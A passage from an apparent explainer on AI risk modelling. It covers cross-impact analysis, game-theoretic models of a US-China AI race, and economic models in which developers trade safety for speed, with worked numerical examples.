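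The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop. If the race affects misuse and a misuse incident could in turn calm or intensify the race, the analyst would have to split the period into steps, so that the race in one year affects misuse in the next, and misuse then affects the race in the year after. Each added step requires more tables.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the probability of whole accident sequences. Its "aspect interaction analysis" examines features of one AI system instead of events in the world: its capabilities, specialist knowledge, "affordances" (such as internet access) and the areas of life it can affect. Assessors ask whether each pair of features could open a new route to harm, amplify an existing risk or change its character.

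When assessors find such a pair, they write a separate scenario and estimate its severity and likelihood. They may break the scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities, for example that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. The matrix that tracks the pairs is optional and doesn't contain conditional probabilities.

This pairwise analysis is closer to an interaction effect in the strict sense than most entries in a cross-impact matrix, because it covers effects that two features have together but neither has alone. But each likelihood band spans at least a factor of ten. A band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would contain both the 5.04% in the worked example and the 1.2% under independence, so the assessment could miss a fourfold difference. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands deliberately, because nobody knows enough to justify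 precise figures.

### Uses in AI risk assessment

Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They strongly recommend the Delphi technique and recommend causal mapping, but give cross-impact analysis the lowest of their three ratings, "encouraged". They caution that it is complicated and can take several months.

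They would save it for important decisions, such as whether a company should release a model. The events in the matrix might be releases by rivals, new funding rounds and the founding of new companies. The company could test how its own release would change the probabilities of these events. They suggest starting with the company's own experts and existing software, some of which is free, and asking the experts for probabilities instead of scores.

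*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) includes cross-impact analysis in a catalogue for people who write safety standards. Its example divides "advances in AI" into advances in hardware and advances in algorithms, which experts then assess together. The catalogue describes measures without saying when to use them, so the entry does not recommend cross-impact analysis or show that any developer has adopted it.

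Koessler and Schuett cite an application of cross-impact analysis to AI, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey. It first appeared as a manuscript in 2022 and was published in the journal *Futures* in 2023. Kilian later wrote the paper on structural risks discussed above.

The study divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as "race dynamics", and each dimension into three or four possible conditions, such as cooperation or an arms race, making 47 conditions in total. Kilian and colleagues sought respondents at universities, AI companies, risk research organisations, online forums and conferences. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much impact it would have. Some respondents reported only basic knowledge of AI safety or governance, and their answers varied more than the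 experts' did.

A "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from human-level ability to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, had the highest impact score, at 88 on a scale of 0 to 100. An arms race scored 86, and AI systems that seek influence scored 84. A fast takeoff had a likelihood score of only 45, compared with 67 for an arms race. The respondents thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years than sooner. They answered before the release of ChatGPT, so the timelines in particular are out of date.

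Kilian and colleagues then paired the conditions and grouped 1,120 pairs with similar scores into four scenarios. In the mildest, countries turn inward and AI advances slowly. In the second, technology companies gain power at the expense of states. In the third, advanced abilities emerge from networks of interacting AI systems. The fourth and most dangerous is a fast takeoff in a non-Western country during an arms race. They present these scenarios as possibilities to think through, not as predictions.

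Respondents in the study rated each condition separately, as instructed, and were not asked how likely one condition would be if another occurred. The study therefore did not estimate interactions in the way Gordon and Helmer intended. Koessler and Schuett classified it as cross-impact analysis, but Kilian and colleagues call their method general morphological analysis, which breaks a problem into dimensions and then looks for combinations of conditions that fit together.

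The scores cannot serve as probabilities because they fail simple coherence checks. The likelihood scores for advanced AI in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and in over 40 years are 42, 66 and 43. These periods hardly overlap, yet the scores add up to 151. The researchers scored each pair by averaging its two likelihoods. Human-level AI has a likelihood of 51 and a competitive takeoff 55, so the pair gets 53. As percentages, these three figures would be impossible, because two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one does. The joint probability would have to be between 6% and 51%, and would be 28% if the two were independent.

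The study also reports correlations between dimensions, including one of 0.993 between race dynamics and the type of organisation that develops advanced AI. This means the two received similar patterns of ratings, which could happen even if no respondent believed that one affects the other.

### Limits and possible remedies

A matrix for n events contains n(n − 1) conditional probabilities, or 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. The 24 risks in the MIT survey would need 552. That survey asked simpler questions, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Bayes' rule halves the number of estimates needed, because P(A given B) determines P(B given A) once the initial probabilities are known. Experts can also skip pairs without a plausible direct link, but each empty cell then reflects an assumption that no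 such link exists.

A complete matrix doesn't determine how likely three events are to occur together. The entries in the R, S, M matrix are consistent with a probability of all three anywhere from 3.2% to 6%. At the lower end, misuse accompanies 19% of the lapses that occur during a race, and at the upper end 36%. The figure of 5.04% depends on the extra assumption that R affects M only through S. Under that assumption, R and S have no interaction effect on M on either the additive or the multiplicative scale.

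Cross-impact analysis can therefore miss the interaction effect altogether, even though it is supposed to estimate interactions. Analysts can fix this by asking experts about particular combinations, for instance by adding "a race and a security lapse" as a separate event. But ten events contain 120 groups of three, too many to examine one by one. Wisakanto and colleagues face the same problem with features of AI systems, and suggest considering larger combinations only where they appear among known or imagined threats.

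Conditional probabilities also differ from causal effects. The example assumes that a race affects security but security does not affect the race, so better security would leave the probability of a race at 60%. Learning that a lapse occurred still raises that probability to 84%, and learning that none occurred lowers it to 54%. Somebody who read these changes as causal effects would wrongly conclude that perfect security makes a race less likely. Analysts can avoid this mistake by drawing a causal map first and by asking what would happen if somebody deliberately prevented an event, rather than what they can infer from its absence.

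Indirect effects can also be counted twice. Suppose the experts correctly say that P(M given R) is 12%, which already includes the race's effect through security. Some simulations adjust the odds of an event every time they settle whether another has happened. They would adjust the odds of M once for the race and again for the presence or absence of a lapse, giving a P(M given R) of about 14%. The race would then seem to raise the probability of misuse by 4 points from its initial 10%, twice the true increase. To prevent this, the analyst can ask only for direct effects, with all other listed events held fixed. In this example, the direct effect of R on M is zero. Experts may find direct effects harder to estimate, because they have to ignore the route that makes a race seem dangerous.

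Koessler and Schuett add that simulations tend to concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing even once in 10,000 runs. More runs help. Analysts can also calculate the probability of a particular catastrophe directly, but only if they have thought of it and included the events that lead to it.

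Finally, the matrix assigns a race a probability of 60% without representing the decisions that lead to it. Developers decide how fast to go, which depends on what they expect their rivals to do. If a rule changes those expectations, the old probabilities may no longer apply. Experts can estimate new ones for each proposed rule, but they need a model of developers' choices to explain why a rule would change what developers do.

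## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Game theorists who model an AI race between states usually mean the United States and China. If that race is a prisoner's dilemma, each government would break an agreement to slow down even if it were certain the other would keep it. If it is an assurance game, each would keep the agreement as long as it trusted the other enough. Researchers have defended both views, and some of their models can produce either game, depending on the parameter values.

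The prize in these models is AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how the idea of a race with China has taken hold in the United States. In 2024 a government commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" To them, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Statements like Trump's don't show which game the two countries are in, because a government that would gladly hold back alongside its rival might still talk about winning if it expected the rival to race.

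### The argument that racing always pays

Dasdan (2025, revised 2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI development with overgrazed pastures, arms races and long working hours. All of them, on this account, meet five conditions:

1. **Many actors:** several independent actors each make their own decisions.
2. **Harm to others:** each actor chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
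3. **Dominance:** each actor does better by seeking an advantage, whatever the others do.
4. **Shared loss:** every actor would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. **Weak enforcement:** obstacles such as the lack of a world government, or the difficulty of checking compliance, stand in the way of a binding agreement.

A game with both dominance and shared loss is a prisoner's dilemma, however many players it has. Dasdan proves that if both conditions hold in a game played once, the only Nash equilibrium is for every player to race. The proof does not establish whether the conditions hold for AI.

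The case for dominance is that racing looks better for the United States whatever China does. If China held back, the United States could gain a decisive lead by racing. If China raced, holding back would leave the United States strategically vulnerable. The same reasoning applies to China. The case for shared loss is that a race leaves less time for safety tests and may end in a catastrophe that nobody wanted.

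A state that expects to win might still prefer the race to shared restraint. Dasdan replies that an AI system that escapes control would also threaten the winner, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that a lead may not last because rivals can copy or steal models. These replies support the claim that a race leaves both states worse off than shared restraint, but they weaken the claim that racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does. If the winner may lose control of its own system, or may soon lose its lead, then racing against a rival that holds back is less attractive too. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is large enough to make a mutual race worse than mutual restraint, but small enough that a state would still choose to race if its rival held back.

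Dasdan acknowledges that the arguments for both conditions are informal. They make dominance and shared loss plausible for the most advanced AI, but do not establish them in general. Dasdan also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly built more drones despite years of international talks about governing weapons. This is good evidence of competitive pressure but, as Dasdan concedes, not of shared loss, because a limit on drones might have favoured one of the two armies.

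### The argument that racing endangers the racer

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument supporters' beliefs that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a state with these beliefs has strong reasons not to race.

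If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, a rival that was falling behind might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Secrecy would not help much, because the rival would keep pace if its spies could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if they couldn't. A decisive advantage also requires very fast progress, since other states would otherwise have time to catch up. That speed leaves little time to develop methods of control. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would also have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, which could end American democracy.

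Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other does, which they call a trust dilemma (also known as an assurance game). This conclusion depends on what happens to a state that races alone. A danger that arises only when both states race would make a mutual race worse, but it wouldn't reduce a state's temptation to race while its rival holds back. Loss of control and preventive attack can reduce that temptation because both could happen to a state racing alone.

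Preventive attack is the more doubtful of the two. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They add that a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. The danger to democracy is real for citizens, but it may not deter officials who would gain power.

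Even in an assurance game, restraint makes sense only if a player thinks its rival is likely enough to hold back too. The probability q that the rival holds back must be at least the loss from holding back alone, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from joining a rival in restraint. With the assurance payoffs used earlier, the loss and the gain are both 1, so q must be at least one half.

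Other payoffs give very different thresholds, so a "trust dilemma" can be fairly easy or nearly impossible to escape. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, interpreted to match their text, are 10 for shared restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine, or about 11%. But they also describe an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. The government considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

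### RAND's model can produce either game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the type of game depends on the values used in the model. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the report as RR-A4245-1, and other papers cite its model as "Abraham et al. (2025)". The prisoner's dilemma in the title is only one of the report's two main results.

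Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

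Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, whatever the rival does, so the expected gain, G, is (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If the rival stays at the baseline, the country also suffers the loss c by accelerating, so it is better off accelerating only if G is greater than c. If the rival accelerates, both countries suffer c anyway, so the country is better off accelerating as long as G is positive.

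Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, which makes G equal to 0.2 × 80 = 16. These figures are invented, but they show how the payoffs to one country change with the shared cost:

| Choices | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| This country alone accelerates | 66 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 28 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 12 |

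If the cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes an assurance game when the cost is 32, because each country then does best to match its rival. The game changes type at c = G.

The model also gives a simple rule for how much trust (q) restraint requires. Restraint always gives up G but saves c only if the rival also shows restraint, so it is worthwhile when q × c is at least G, or q ≥ G ÷ c. With a cost of 32, the threshold is again 16 ÷ 32, or one half. At a cost of 160, it would be 10%. At a cost of 10, it would be 160%, so no amount of trust would be enough.

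Abraham and colleagues then let AGI arrive at an uncertain time and add interim returns, the benefits that each country gets from ordinary AI progress while it waits. Suppose that each keeps to one pace throughout and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round. With c = 10, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if a country earns at least 0.67 more per round from shared restraint than from accelerating alone. With c = 32, it stops being one if accelerating alone earns over 1.78 more. Small but steady commercial gains can thus change the game when AGI seems far away. (The report also considers countries that punish each other for accelerating, which belongs with the question of repeated play.)

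Beliefs matter because governments act on the costs they expect. The basic model makes the acknowledged simplification that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. If one government instead believes c is 10 and the other believes it is 32, the less worried government accelerates whatever the other does. The more worried one, if it knows this, accelerates as well, since it can no longer avoid the cost. Dasdan makes the same point with an example of two unequal players, where mutual racing can be the only equilibrium even though racing is dominant for just one of them. Persuading only one government of the danger may therefore achieve little.

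Other simplifications could change the result in either direction. If a second racer added to the danger, restraint would have some benefit even if the rival accelerated. If the follower gained more than the winner, for instance by copying the technology cheaply, G would be negative and neither country would have a reason to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate A, B, x or c for the United States and China, so their report explains when the race would be a prisoner's dilemma but does not show that it is one.

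### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a selfish state would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause temporarily to make the technology safe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so if the winner takes everything, losing is worth 0. Each state loses C in a catastrophe.

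The danger depends only on the winner's own choice, with no risk if it paused and a 15% chance of catastrophe if it raced. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely and don't measure the effect of a pause.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82% chance of winning in the paper's main scenario. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 once C is greater than about 1.6. Above that point, a state would rather pause if its rival pauses.

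If its rival races, a state that pauses reduces its chance of winning from 50% to 18%. But pausing also lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, because the more careful state might still win. This reduction in risk is worth the lower chance of winning only if C is greater than about 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the two states are in an assurance game. At C = 4, for example, pausing is the better choice if the rival is at least 31% likely to pause.

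Their formulas give these thresholds for evenly matched states in the three settings that the paper maps:

| Setting | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

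A smaller prize makes restraint easier, and so does more uncertainty about who would win, since racing then buys less of an advantage.

C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than a safe defeat in a winner-takes-all contest. A government that considers defeat by China as bad as human extinction has a C of zero and will race. Katzke and Futerman assume that states see defeat and extinction as equally bad but still expect restraint, because in their account mutual restraint means nobody builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues, like RAND, assume that the race eventually has a winner even if states are careful. Whether an agreement stops the technology or only slows it can therefore matter as much as how dangerous the technology is.

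An unequal contest can also produce a result that occurs in neither of the two standard games. Suppose the leading state would win 80% of the time if both states made the same choice, and C is 3. The formulas then imply that the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the trailing state races to catch up. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning to 47%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

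The paper argues that governments increasingly worry about losing control, and cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still care more about winning the race than about losing control. The paper itself says the scope for a moratorium currently appears limited.

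### Why a worse catastrophe might deter nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025, revised 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its model, two states are close to deploying AGI, and each decides whether to go first or let the other do so. A safe system is worth V to the state that deploys it and, in the most extreme version of the model, nothing to the other. If the system is unsafe, each state loses D.

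Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100, D is 1,000, deployment costs 10 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130. The state that waits for its rival to deploy can expect −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Both are large losses, but going first is better by 70. If D rises to 10,000, the payoffs become −1,930 and −2,000, and the difference is still 70 because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys first.

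Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of values in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In the example, the region runs from a V of 12.5, above which going first beats following, to 262.5, above which deployment has a positive expected value. A worse catastrophe doesn't change the decision to deploy, but it widens the region. If D is 10,000, the upper limit rises to 2,512.5. According to Tan, nuclear deterrence is different because a state that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue.

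It may seem that this result follows from the equal harm to both states. But the harm is also equal in RAND's model and in that of Roussel and colleagues, where a large enough catastrophe does encourage restraint. The models disagree because of what they assume about the effect of a state's own restraint on the probability of catastrophe:

| Model | Effect of restraint if the rival restrains | Effect of restraint if the rival races |
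|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Avoids the shared cost | None |
| Roussel and colleagues | Cuts the risk from 12% to zero | Cuts the risk from 15% to 12% |
| Tan | Not considered | None |

Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy anyway with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. Suppose instead that the rival also waits with probability q, and that both states get a payoff of 0 if neither deploys. The expected payoff from waiting becomes −200 × (1 − q), which is better than −130 if q is greater than 35%. If D is 10,000, waiting is better once q exceeds 3.5%, so the larger catastrophe now makes restraint easier. Conversely, if the risk in the moratorium model stayed at 15% whenever anyone raced, no value of C would make pausing the better choice against a racing rival.

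Tan defends the assumption by saying the model describes the final stage of a race already under way, whereas RAND's model describes the choice to begin one. The result is therefore a warning about the late stage of a race rather than a general law. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, American restraint could still affect whether a race to superintelligence happens. But the moratorium model may make pausing alone look better than it is. The model ends when one state succeeds, and Roussel and colleagues admit that the loser might go on to build its own, possibly unsafe, system.

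The danger can become a reason to race. If a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first appears to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With D at 1,000, that adds 100 to the advantage of going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Both states can believe their own system is safer, though at most one can be right.

The two papers therefore imply different reactions to a limited AI disaster that frightened governments. Roussel and colleagues would expect a moratorium to become more attractive if governments saw losing control as more damaging. Tan predicts that the race would continue unless the disaster led governments to change the payoffs, and that it might speed up if each side trusted only its own safety work.

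### The quantities that decide the matter

A single inequality can approximate all three models. Let G be the value of racing, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe. A state's own racing raises the probability of catastrophe by a if its rival holds back, and by b if the rival races. If G is the same in both cases, restraint pays when

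(q × a + (1 − q) × b) × L ≥ G

If a × L is smaller than G, a state does better by racing even when its rival is certain to hold back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If b × L is larger than G, the state does better by holding back even when its rival races, assuming that a is at least as large as b. If G lies between b × L and a × L, the state is in an assurance game, and its choice depends on q, its trust in the other side. Tan in effect sets both b and q to zero, which removes L from the calculation.

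The value of winning may be smaller than supporters of a race believe. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and other analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. The loss from a catastrophe could be enormous, but it affects the decision only through a and b. None of these papers measures how much one country's racing adds to the danger, which probably depends on whether others are already racing.

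Governments can raise q by letting each other verify what they are doing, but this can prevent a race only if a × L is at least G.

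## How do competition and shared danger combine to speed up AI development?

The models of a race between states give each side two choices, such as racing or restraint, but companies can also go a little faster or slower and spend a little more or less on safety. Two forces push them towards speed: competition for first place and the hazard externality, meaning that others bear most of the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much danger each force would cause alone and how much arises only when they act together. His work builds on simpler models of how developers trade safety for a lead.

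### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the trade-off between safety and winning the race, and later papers on AI races often build on it. In the model, n developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

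A developer receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each developer's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race. If μ is small, a developer can easily overtake a more capable rival by taking fewer precautions.

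Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the developers are then in the same position, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. In return, it accepts an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

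s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two developers choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Five developers choose one fifth, and it is 80%. An additional rival doesn't change the gain from cutting safety, but it reduces the cost, because a developer that would probably have lost anyway adds little to the danger by being careless. Lower enmity helps. If e falls to 0.5, two developers take every precaution, and the risk with five falls to 60%.

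Knowing more about rivals increases the danger. If all capabilities are public, the strongest developer always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can choose. If e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could overtake it only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so it has no reason to try. If the lead were zero, the leader would take no precautions. With two developers and both μ and e equal to 1, publishing everyone's capabilities raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%.

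Adding rivals can raise or lower the danger. If each developer knows only its own capability, only weak developers take risks, and a weak developer is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the formulas give a risk of about 2% for two developers and 0.5% for five. With μ at 1, where cutting safety does more to help a developer win, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

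These percentages apply only to the model, since nobody has measured μ or e. The developers also choose only once and, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, cannot watch each other and react. The model contains no dates, so it shows how a race reduces safety but not how much sooner AI arrives.

### When developers race towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a developer's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more developers, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

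Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of developers passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for them, yet they still race. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would affect a developer whether or not it took part, so the developer "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's "suicide region" applies the same reasoning to two states.

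A much simpler model than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how a critical number can arise. N developers have equal parts of a fixed pool of resources. Each puts a fraction z of its part into speed and the rest into safety, and z is also the probability that its AGI causes a catastrophe. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every developer 100. When AGI arrives, the developers can together expect

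100 × (1 − z) − N × 100 × z

because only one of them collects the prize, but all of them suffer the loss. If z is 25%, the total is positive for two developers, zero for three and negative for more.

Each developer increases its speed until a little more no longer pays. A better chance of winning now is worth 100(1 − z) − 100z. But more speed also makes its own AGI more dangerous, which costs 200z, and winning ends a race that was worth some amount U to the developer. In equilibrium, therefore,

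100(1 − z) − 100z − 200z = U, so z = (100 − U) ÷ 400

Suppose the developers discount the future at 5% a year, and spending the whole pool on speed would bring AGI at a rate of 30% a year. Then z is about 23% with two developers, 25% with three and 27% with six. Each of the six can expect to lose about 9.5, but one that gave up while the others carried on could expect to lose about 16.

The simple model also reproduces a result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe when there are fewer developers than the critical number and raises it when there are more. In the example, ten times the resources would lower the risk from 23% to 21% with two developers and raise it from 27% to 29% with six. This happens because developers discount the outcome less when it arrives earlier. If they expect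 a gain, U rises and they have less reason to sacrifice safety to win. If they expect a loss, U falls further below zero and they have more reason to do so, since winning is the only compensation. Limiting computing resources could therefore make AGI safer in a crowded industry and more dangerous in a concentrated one, although it would delay AGI in both.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, an earlier paper by one of the three, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. Its developers each choose how much freedom, x, to give their technology. The least cautious choice determines the danger for everybody, and a developer wins with probability

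xᵅ ÷ (the sum of xᵅ for all developers)

where α measures how decisive an advantage is. Starting from equal positions, a small proportional increase in x raises a developer's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1) ÷ N². This is 1/4 with two developers, 2/9 with three and 4/25 with five, so stepping ahead gains less in a crowd. The loss from a catastrophe hardly changes. By Polborn's formula, recklessness is greatest with exactly two rivals if winning is worth less than a catastrophe costs.

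The two papers differ on whose recklessness determines the danger. In Polborn's model, it is the most reckless developer's, so a developer that holds back while a rival is reckless protects nobody. All developers therefore end up as reckless as the one that most wants to win. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a developer's own safety spending reduces the danger if that developer reaches AGI first. So the number of competitors alone isn't enough to tell whether a merger would make an industry safer.

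### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model of the race includes dates. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a share x of its computing power to devote to making models more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout. Another 5% goes into safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months.

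In the main scenario, three developers each put 50% into capability research and finish in 18 months. At any other share, the number of months T follows from

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50% ÷ x)

Cutting the share of computing power used for research from 50% to 25% delays arrival only to about 22 months. This is because, in the model, quadrupling research computing just doubles the pace, and a slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage. Even a developer that uses only 0.06% for research finishes in 69 months, because its total computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in that time.

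The danger at any moment is a monthly rate, the hazard:

hazard = (danger of having models this capable + danger of training stronger ones) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge. It grows by about 1.03 a year, so each year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%. Three quarters of this cumulative hazard comes from the second half of the capability range, which a developer at full speed covers in the last three months.

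When developers delay, they reach each stage with more safety knowledge but spend more months exposed to danger. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the "value of a month", V. At the racing speed, V is 8.3% a month, so if all three developers arrived one month later, H would fall by about 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. V is much smaller at slow speeds, because by then safety research has removed most of the danger that further delay could prevent.

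### Where each developer stops slowing down

The probability that a developer wins the commercial prize depends on all the arrival dates. In a logit contest, it is

p = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) for all developers)

The parameter κ (kappa) sets how much a lead improves a developer's chance of winning. If κ is zero, the winner is random and speed makes no difference. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

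Each developer seeks to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Π × p + B)

The first factor is the probability that no developer causes a catastrophe, which would wipe out every developer's stake. The second discounts later income at a rate r of 0.25% a month. In the brackets, Π is the prize and B is what a surviving developer is worth without it. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's total value (π = 0.5), so with three developers it is worth 3B.

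Suppose that one of three level developers considers arriving a month later:

- **Discounting** costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff.
- **The contest** costs it 2.5%. Its chance of winning falls by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B out of an expected 2B.
- **Safety** improves by only V/3, because its own models cause a third of the industry's hazard.

The delay is worthwhile if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so the developer stops slowing down when V reaches 8.25%, or 8.3% rounded. For any number of developers, the same reasoning gives

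V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Without the contest, the last term disappears and developers stop at V = Nr, or 0.75% a month. They would slow down much further, but each would still ignore the danger to the others. A rule that sets the same research share for everyone moves all arrival dates together, so it cannot change anyone's chance of winning. It also takes the whole hazard into account. The best share for the developers as a group is where V = r, or 0.25% a month.

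A further case keeps the contest but makes each developer count all the hazard from its own research. It then compares V, not V/3, with the same private cost of 2.75%. The four cases lead to very different speeds:

| Forces at work | Developers stop when V equals | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (common rule) | r = 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
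| Hazard externality alone | Nr = 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest alone | r + κ(N − 1)π ÷ N = 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Both (race) | Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

This ordering holds only if V rises with the research share, so that developers who require more benefit from a month of delay go faster. V does rise this way over the relevant range of the main scenario, but not for every set of inputs.

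The number of developers also matters. With two developers instead of three, the research share falls to 11% and the probability of catastrophe to 53%. With four or five, developers put everything not reserved for safety into research, and the probability is 81%. When a developer is added, each of the others takes into account a smaller part of the hazard and has another rival to take the prize from. If an extra developer instead adds its own hazard to the total, research shares can fall as the industry grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

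### The interaction effect

The four probabilities give an interaction effect, calculated as described at the start. With neither force, the risk is 6%. The hazard externality alone adds 6 percentage points and the contest alone adds 27, so if the effects were additive, the risk with both would be 39%. It is 75%, so the interaction effect is 36 points, more than half of the total increase from 6%.

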